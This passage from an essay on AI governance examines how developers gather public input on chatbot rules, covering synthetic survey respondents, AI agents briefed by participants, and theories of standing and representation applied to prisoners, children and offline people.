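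*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested such corrections on three surveys repeated over time. The best combination of training and correction brought the average error below 3%, and adding synthetic answers made the estimates more precise than those based on human answers alone. The study recommends using most of the human answers to correct the model rather than to train it, and calls for more tests on subgroups.

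How much the model adds depends on how well its predictions track individual answers. If the developer has a very large number of predictions and combines them with the interviews in the best way:

effective number of interviews = actual interviews ÷ (1 − correlation²)

With a correlation of 0.7, 200 interviews combined with a model would give as much information as about 392 interviews alone. With the correlation of 0.2 from the digital twin studies, they would give only as much as about 208. In the second case, almost all of the information would come from the interviews, which would have a margin of error of about 7 points without any model.

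It also matters whom the developer interviews. If the developer corrects the model with interviews of 200 older people from an online panel, it learns how wrong the model is about older people who use the internet. If the model is 5 points too high for them, the developer would lower its estimate for offline people from 60% to 55% and still be 20 points off. This correction assumes that the model's errors are the same for online and offline people, just as weighting assumes that their opinions are the same.

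*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) explains that the number of interviews needed depends on the response rate, the subgroup and how much opinions vary, among other things. A developer with many questions would also like to focus its interviews on those the model gets wrong, but *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that nobody knows which those are before the survey starts.

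A small validation sample can be enough if it is a random sample of the missing group. The developer still has to visit care homes, get permission from prisons or knock on doors, though perhaps fewer times than it would without a model. The model may also be useful before the interviews, for suggesting principles and spotting confusing questions. A bad suggestion does little harm if real people vote on it later.

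### Agents briefed by a real person

A model can also represent someone who has told it what they want. Instead of guessing from a profile, the model interviews the person and then argues for their views in a discussion with other people's agents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans. Each participant helped divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

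1. In the baseline, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.
2. With pluralistic agents, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
3. In direct discussion, the participant argued with the other agents in person.

Most participants preferred taking part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, direct discussion averaged 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the baseline 6.1. Anthis and colleagues also report how much of the gap between the baseline and direct discussion the agents recovered:

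share recovered = (agents − baseline) ÷ (direct discussion − baseline)

By this measure, the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. But the study measured satisfaction in three ways, and the 68% matches only the questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same formula gives lower figures for the other two. The table shows how far each process scored above the baseline, in standard deviations.

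| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

"Direct" participation also meant debating with four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up. None of the participants took part in a discussion with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to imagine such a discussion, they split evenly on whether they would prefer it to having an agent.

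Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, so the agents seem to have done better than a guess from a demographic label. But participants could be satisfied with an inaccurate agent, and one felt that the others had "steamrolled" their agent. People who already used or liked AI were more satisfied with all three processes. Anthis and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific and acknowledge that future studies should include people who don't use online survey platforms. Joan might like having an agent much less than these participants did.

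An agent's influence also depended on its instructions. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing *simulated* people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one particular model. Someone new to AI might ask their agent to be brief and polite, and get less than a confident user who had learned to give more effective instructions. Organisers could reduce this advantage by giving every agent the same model and word limit and changing the speaking order each round.

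Someone still has to reach a person before an agent can represent them. A prisoner whom the warden won't let anyone interview can't brief an agent, and neither can a migrant who is afraid to give an opinion. But if a developer can reach someone only once, an agent could represent that person in later discussions. For example, an interviewer could visit Joan, explain what a chatbot is and spend an hour recording her views, and her agent could then take part in several discussions over the following months.

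The developer knows where Joan lives, so it could also check this agent. At the end of the visit, the interviewer could ask her ten more questions, withhold her answers from the agent and see how many it predicts correctly. The agent should abstain when a discussion moves to something Joan never mentioned, since it would otherwise be guessing from her age like any other model. Someone should phone her now and then to tell her what the agent has said on her behalf, so she can correct or withdraw it.

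## Who has a claim to be heard, and when can someone else represent them?

Joan can correct or dismiss an AI agent that she briefed herself, so it has her permission to speak for her. A language model that predicts her opinions from her age doesn't have that permission, no matter how accurate its predictions are. A developer might object that Joan isn't a customer and so has no claim to a say. Such a claim is usually called standing, and a collective decision ought to take account of the values of everyone who has it.

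### Choices that come before any survey

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals to make AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society. The appeal is obvious, since it seems unfair for a few programmers to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Some designers may also hope to avoid hard ethical decisions by leaving them to the public. Baum replies that society has no single combined view for them to find. Designers first have to choose:

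- whose values count (standing)
- how to find out what those people value (measurement)
- how to combine the results (aggregation)

AI developers can't leave it to the public to decide who should be heard and who can represent others, because a vote on who may vote still needs a first group of voters. In the US, for example, women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Each choice can change the outcome. Baum describes an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that learns from her views on how people should drive will save energy. Either could be said to follow her values.

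Combining the answers can be just as awkward. Suppose three equally large groups rank three ways for a chatbot to respond to a question about a new pain:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent chatbot users | Suggest a diagnosis | Ask more questions | Send the person to a doctor |
| Occasional users | Ask more questions | Send the person to a doctor | Suggest a diagnosis |
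| Offline people | Send the person to a doctor | Suggest a diagnosis | Ask more questions |

Two of the three groups prefer a diagnosis to more questions, two prefer more questions to a doctor, and two prefer a doctor to a diagnosis. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers another. This is Condorcet's paradox, which he described in 1785. If the sample leaves out the offline group, the paradox disappears. Asking more questions then loses to neither alternative, and the developer may think it has found a compromise that suits everybody.

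Developers also make these choices without noticing. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum, who wrote the 2020 article) and Slavkovik point out that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views only implicitly. For example, a company that trains a model on paid raters' choices gives those raters standing, even if nobody decided they should have it.

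### Users, citizens or everyone affected

A developer that gives standing only to its users leaves out other people its product can harm. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed them. If the cars learn only from their passengers, they may drive faster and pollute more, at the expense of people who never ride in them. Similarly, a landlord can use a chatbot to write an eviction letter to a tenant who has never used the chatbot. But users know the product and suffer first when it gives a bad answer, and they can fairly say that many questions, such as how long or formal an answer should be, are mostly their own business.

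Another option is to give standing to the citizens or residents of a country. Political theorists defend this with the all-subjected principle, under which everyone who must obey a government's laws should have a say in them. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. It is fairly clear who belongs to a country, each voter gets one vote, and the government can force a company to comply with the result.

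A chatbot's rules apply far beyond the country whose residents a developer surveys. The political scientist Robert Dahl had a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. A Nigerian user of an American chatbot could make the same argument for being included in a survey of US adults.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) summarises a chapter in which Anna Stilz defends national boundaries. She argues that a people with shared values and priorities may govern itself, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine its self-government. Applied to chatbots, her argument would support letting Nigerians set rules for chatbots in Nigeria, but not applying American preferences everywhere.

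It is also unclear whether a chatbot's rules resemble laws. Most people can switch chatbots, but a prisoner whose only available therapist is an AI system can't, and neither can someone whose welfare office uses AI to assess claims. Even for ordinary laws, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with the best account of what it means to be subject to the law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the broader all-affected principle.

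Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Suppose a developer can either add a small language to its product or improve the product for blind people. Its choice determines whether the decision affects that language's speakers or blind people. Because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made, Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle should include everyone it could *possibly* affect. That group extends well beyond these two, since the developer could also have spent the money on many other projects for other people. Goodin accepts that in principle this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", though he admits that it isn't practical.

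Lagerspetz objects that the principle then fails to draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. If a world vote is impractical, it doesn't follow that the next-largest group should decide, because the same obstacles may also count against a national vote.

Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with another million unaffected people allowed to vote. The million could defeat the affected group even by voting at random. Goodin expects people with nothing at stake to vote this way, and thinks they would do no damage because their votes would cancel out. But one side would typically lead by about 1,000 votes, as many as the affected group has, so that group would lose about one time in six even if it voted unanimously. Lagerspetz also points out that people with little at stake often vote on prejudice or mistaken ideas. If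 51% of the million vote the same way, that side leads by 20,000 votes. A developer deciding how a chatbot should describe pictures to blind people therefore has good reason not to put the question to a vote of the general public.

The best defence of the all-affected principle is that people can have influence without having an equal vote. Fung and Gray list weaker forms, such as a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review how they affect people. Some theorists would give more influence to people with more at stake. The principle could also serve as an early warning, prompting an investigation when a decision hurts people who had no influence over it. Fung and Gray note that most theorists in their volume apply the principle to companies and other organisations as well as governments.

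This weaker version is the most useful of the answers for an AI developer. A company can't poll 8 billion people about every rule, but it can ask who bears the consequences of each proposed rule and check whether anyone like them took part. Standing would then vary by question, with users deciding about tone and a much wider group having a say on eviction letters.

### What makes someone a representative

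Even people with standing can't all take part in person, so someone may have to represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from the work of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who wrote in 1967 that to represent is to "make present again". Her account suggests several tests, which Joan could apply to anyone who claimed to speak for her:

- Authorisation: did she give this person the role, for example by voting?
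- Accountability: can she remove them if they do it badly?
- Resemblance: are they like her, or have they lived through similar things?
- Acting for her: do they advance her interests?

Pitkin also discusses symbolic representation, in which someone stands for a group because its members accept them as doing so.

A representative can pass one test and fail another. A 70-year-old woman on an online panel resembles Joan in some ways, but Joan didn't choose her and doesn't know she exists. Joan's representative in Congress may be a 40-year-old man who is constantly online, but she can vote against him.

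Good intentions aren't enough to justify deciding for other people, either. Fung and Gray describe a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich about the Gates Foundation's work on HIV in Botswana. About $100 million in funding helped sharply reduce AIDS deaths, but infant and maternal deaths rose over the same period. Some critics think the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. People in Botswana had little chance to influence the foundation's decisions. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should have given them influence even if the programme had harmed nobody, because deciding for people what is good for them is disrespectful.

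A person can sometimes represent others legitimately without their votes. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge uses the term "surrogate representation" for legislators acting for people outside their own district, as a gay member of Congress might for gay people across the country. She argues that the traditional test of accountability doesn't fit this case, but that several standards for the quality of discussion in the system as a whole do. For an AI developer, this could mean consulting more than one prisoners' organisation and checking whether their arguments reached the people who write the rules.

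Mansbridge also separates two meanings of accountability: that people can punish a representative, and that the representative has to explain what they did and why. A charity that speaks for homeless people can rarely give them a way to punish it, but it can easily explain its actions and reasons to them.

In *The Representative Claim*, Michael Saward (2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others may dispute, rather than a fact that an election creates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the person making the claim presents someone, or a group, to an audience as standing for others. A developer makes such a claim when it tells journalists that 1,000 survey participants express what "the public" wants. Satisfying the audience doesn't settle whether the claim is democratic. In his later summary, *Making Representations*, Saward says a claim gains democratic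 legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For the developer's claim, that constituency is the public, including people who never heard of the survey.

The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that people become informal representatives when others treat them as speaking for a group, even if they don't know about it or don't want it. This could easily happen to the only former prisoner in a workshop on AI. Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting several former prisoners and asking each for their own views rather than what prisoners think.

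### Predicting an answer and having the right to give it

Relatives and language models often predict people's opinions badly. Even if a model could predict every vote correctly, few people would accept it as a replacement for an election, because voters also have the right to change their minds, refuse to take part or vote for a candidate the model rates as a poor match for them. Similarly, under English law, someone with the right legal authority can consent to medical treatment for a person who has lost the ability to make decisions, but nobody can decide how that person should vote.

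Conversely, a representative can have authority without being good at predicting what the person they represent would say. If Joan asks her niece to attend a meeting for her, the niece may say something Joan disagrees with, and Joan can then complain or send someone else.

The table applies this to some possible stand-ins. The answers are typical ones, and there are exceptions to most of them.

| Stand-in | Chosen by the person? | Can the person correct or dismiss it? | Shares the person's experience? |
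|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Sometimes | Usually, if they learn what was said | Sometimes |
| Advocacy organisation | By its members | Members can | Depends on who runs it |
| Former prisoner, for current ones | Rarely | Rarely | Partly |
| Court-appointed guardian | No | Only through the court | Rarely |
| Language model given a profile | No | No | No |
| AI agent the person briefed | Yes | Yes, if they can see what it says | No |

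A developer can still use a prediction of a person's views from someone with no authority to represent them, but it should label the result a prediction and not count it as the person's vote.

### Prisoners

Most prisoners can form and express opinions, so they need a representative only if someone prevents them from answering. The strongest case for leaving them out comes from the dispute over whether they should vote in elections.

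John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged the British law barring convicted prisoners from voting. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled 12 to 5 in his favour in *Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2)*. The British government had argued that the ban punished offenders and encouraged respect for the law. The judges accepted that a country may have such aims and may restrict some prisoners' votes. But this ban covered about 48,000 people, whatever their crimes or the length of their sentences, and the court found no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed whether the ban was proportionate.

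Critics objected mainly that people who commit serious crimes forfeit their share in governing, and that elected politicians should settle the matter, not judges. In 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The legal scholar Peter Ramsay has made a less familiar argument, that voting depends on civil liberties which prisoners lack. Britain eventually made only small changes, such as letting prisoners vote while on temporary release, and the Council of Europe closed the case in 2018.

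The critics' arguments don't carry over well to AI surveys, even if they are right about elections. Someone who answers a survey doesn't govern anyone. Laws that take away prisoners' votes apply after a conviction, whereas an AI developer has no authority to punish people. Many people in jail are still awaiting trial, and unconvicted prisoners in Britain can vote. Ramsay's argument is the strongest here because prisoners can't freely discuss AI or try new products, but that is a reason to give them information and privacy before surveying them.

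The court's remark about Parliament applies rather well to AI developers, who seem to have left prisoners out without ever considering whether they should. Getting permission from a prison is slow and expensive, and a developer may honestly say it couldn't afford it. But it shouldn't present former prisoners or a language model as an equally good alternative.

### Children

Children are a harder case because their abilities grow gradually. Philosophers often set the problem aside. Lagerspetz, for instance, limits the all-affected principle to competent adults. Baum notes that excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of the world's population, but suggests that this may not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. Parents can more plausibly represent their children's interest in safety than their children's opinions.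 Common Sense Media's European survey, for example, found teenagers far more hopeful than parents about AI's effect on learning.

Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children who can form their own views have a right to express them on all matters that affect them, and adults should give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, though the US has not.

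Political theorists have proposed several ways to represent children in elections, and each has a rough equivalent in a survey.

Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and the political theorist David Runciman has argued for lowering it to six. The usual objection is that young children would vote as a parent or teacher told them to. Supporters reply that nobody tests adults for independence or knowledge. A developer has an easier task than a government because it can choose questions to suit each age, such as letting eight-year-olds help decide how a homework assistant should behave.

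**Extra votes for parents.** In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny suggested letting parents vote on their children's behalf. This would give families more influence but could leave out children's own opinions. If a quarter of the population are children and 30% of adults are their parents, parents' share of the vote would rise from 30% to 47.5%. A developer that weights parents' answers to make up for missing children would have much the same effect. The philosopher John Wall offers a better version, in which a parent holds the vote only until the child asks for it. In a survey, a parent could answer for a toddler, and the child could take over once they wanted to and could understand the questions.

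**Appointed guardians.** In 1981, Norway became the first country to appoint an ombudsman for children. Such officials represent children's interests but answer to the state rather than to children. They suit questions about babies. For example, a baby has an interest in whether a company keeps video from an AI baby monitor, but has no opinion about it. Lagerspetz would say that representing someone who can't authorise a representative may improve a decision but isn't a form of participation. For older children, a guardian can add legal knowledge to a survey but shouldn't replace the survey.

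### People who are offline

Offline adults can speak and vote, and nobody doubts their competence. The argument against including them is that they don't use the product, which is reasonable for some questions. An offline adult has little at stake in whether a chatbot uses emojis, although they might start using a chatbot later.

Joan has much more at stake than most customers if her bank replaces its telephone staff with an AI system. In another chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, Thomas Christiano observes that people with the most at stake in a bargain often have the least power in it, because their alternatives are worse. Other customers who dislike the new system can use the website instead. Joan can't, so she is less likely to get a say in the bank's decision.

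Before a survey, a developer could sort its questions by whom the answers affect. It should ask offline people about telephone services, public benefits, medical care and jobs, but could skip questions about settings that only users will see.

### Fixed rules instead of surveys

Some critics think developers shouldn't rely on observed preferences. Rodemann and colleagues use the term "empirical alignment" for training AI systems to match what people do or choose. The people observed have usually selected themselves, and training builds the resulting bias into the model, where it is hard to separate from everything else the model learned. People's preferences may also change as they use AI, so a developer could end up training on opinions that earlier models shaped.

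They prefer what they call prescriptive alignment, in which developers state principles in advance, partly because they think people are better at agreeing on sensible principles than at following them. For example, most people accept that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Yet in experiments with many options, people often make choices that break this rule. A system that learns from their choices would copy the mistake.

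Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their view with two methods that a language model can use to pick its next word. The first scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the second on a measure of coherence and variety, qualities the researchers had defined in advance. Human evaluators preferred the second, by 66% to 34% on coherence and 59% to 41% on fluency, so imitating people isn't always the best way to please them. But the researchers needed people's judgments to find that out, so the example also supports asking people.

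They also classify AI constitutions as prescriptive. Collective Constitutional AI falls between their categories because its principles were explicit but came from a vote. It made the rules easier to inspect but did not remove the bias in who voted.

Rodemann and colleagues don't propose specific rights for groups missing from the data, but others have argued for protecting people this way. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people's agency, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. It recommends limiting what anyone may decide, just as individuals may not injure others, instead of asking who should decide. In the chapters that Fung and Gray summarise, Stilz adds that a vote may not protect a small minority such as the Navajo, because the majority can always outvote them. Joseph Carens similarly argues that the most important questions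 about immigration are about which policies are just, rather than who helps make them.

Fixed rights could help people whom surveys miss. American prisoners are so few that even if all of them supported a rule protecting them, their votes would add less than a percentage point to its support in a national vote. A developer could instead forbid its models from ever helping prison staff retaliate against someone who complained, and that rule would apply whether or not any prisoner answered a survey.

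But someone still has to choose the rights. Baum points out that when a designer alone picks an AI system's ethics, only the designer has standing. Choosing a fixed set of principles also raises many of the same questions as running a survey, such as whether to count future generations. And rights can conflict in ways that only become clear in particular cases. A child who tells a chatbot about being bullied has a right to both privacy and protection. Adults might not guess how children would balance the two, or that some children would stop talking to the chatbot if it told their parents.

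People can also manipulate surveys. Baum's later article, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses how someone could try to change society's values to change the behaviour of an AI system that follows those values. Fixed rights would limit the damage, although a company can write rights that serve its own interests.

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued, in Huang and colleagues' summary, that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. If the procedure gives no party an arbitrary advantage, people may accept the result even when they disagree with it. Huang's team presents its own method as one attempt at this, since every participant had an equal chance to express views and vote. That makes it fair among participants, but Joan had no chance to participate,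 and owning a computer seems a fairly arbitrary advantage in a vote about how machines should treat people.

Gabriel also considered the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position in society. In experiments published in 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant in a group game. Those who didn't know whether they would start with an advantage more often chose for the assistant to help the worst-off player. A developer could ask participants to choose rules for an AI therapist as if they might end up in prison. This may make them more considerate of people who are missing, but they would still need to hear from prisoners first to learn what prison is like.

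Combining rights with surveys is therefore better than using either alone. A developer could set a few minimum protections that no vote can remove, consult the affected groups on how to word them, and leave other questions to a survey.

### What an online sample allows a developer to say

Huang and colleagues describe their participants as a representative sample of US adults, despite the online recruitment and the familiarity filter. The sample was representative only in that it matched the population on a few traits, such as age and income.

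The word also invites confusion with political representation. Even a perfect random sample of Americans only *resembles* the public, which is one of Pitkin's tests. The public didn't authorise the participants and can't remove them. The claims a developer might make therefore need quite different evidence:

| Claim | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| "Most participants supported this rule" | An accurate count |
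| "Most US adults who are online support it" | Evidence that participants resemble other internet users |
| "Most Americans support it" | Data on people who are offline or in institutions, or a majority too large for them to overturn |
| "The public approved it" | A decision by voters or by a body that answers to them |

Most online surveys of volunteers can safely support only the first claim. Weighting and a good reference sample may justify the second. The third can sometimes be justified too. For example, if 90% of internet users in a country support a rule and only 5% of adults are offline, at least 85.5% of all adults support it, provided the 90% is accurate. No survey can justify the fourth.

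An honest summary can be short. Huang's team could have written that about 1,000 US adults favoured these principles, that a survey company had recruited them online, that they already knew about generative AI, and that nobody under 18, in prison or without internet access took part. A developer should put such a summary next to the main result, since few readers will look for it in an appendix.

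### When asking isn't worth the burden

Developers could recruit more prisoners, children and offline people and then ignore what they say. In 1969, the American planner Sherry Arnstein called consultation without any guarantee of influence a form of tokenism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Suzanne Dovi distinguishes between attending, speaking and having a vote. A homeless man might attend a workshop and speak at length without having a vote on the chatbot's rules.

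Taking part is also harder on some people than others. An hour-long interview may bore a student, but it can put a prisoner at risk if a guard overhears it, and a migrant may spend weeks worrying about who has the recording. Payment compensates people for their time better than for this kind of fear.

Participants can have influence without always getting their way. OpenAI, for example, adopted some of the changes that came out of its study and rejected others. Being heard and then losing is a normal part of democracy, but participants have no influence if no answer could have changed anything. Before starting interviews, a developer should write down which decisions are still open and what result would change them. It might decide that an AI therapist will stop reporting drug use to staff if most prisoners say they would otherwise avoid the therapist. If the developer can't name any such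 result, it should not interview people at risk unless the findings would be useful to someone else, such as a regulator.

The developer should also tell participants in advance what their answers can't change. Huang's moderators removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. The person who wrote it may have thought it was the most important rule. Afterwards, the developer owes participants an explanation of what it did with their answers, a form of accountability that doesn't require an election. The explanation has to reach them by a channel they can use, which for Joan means a letter.
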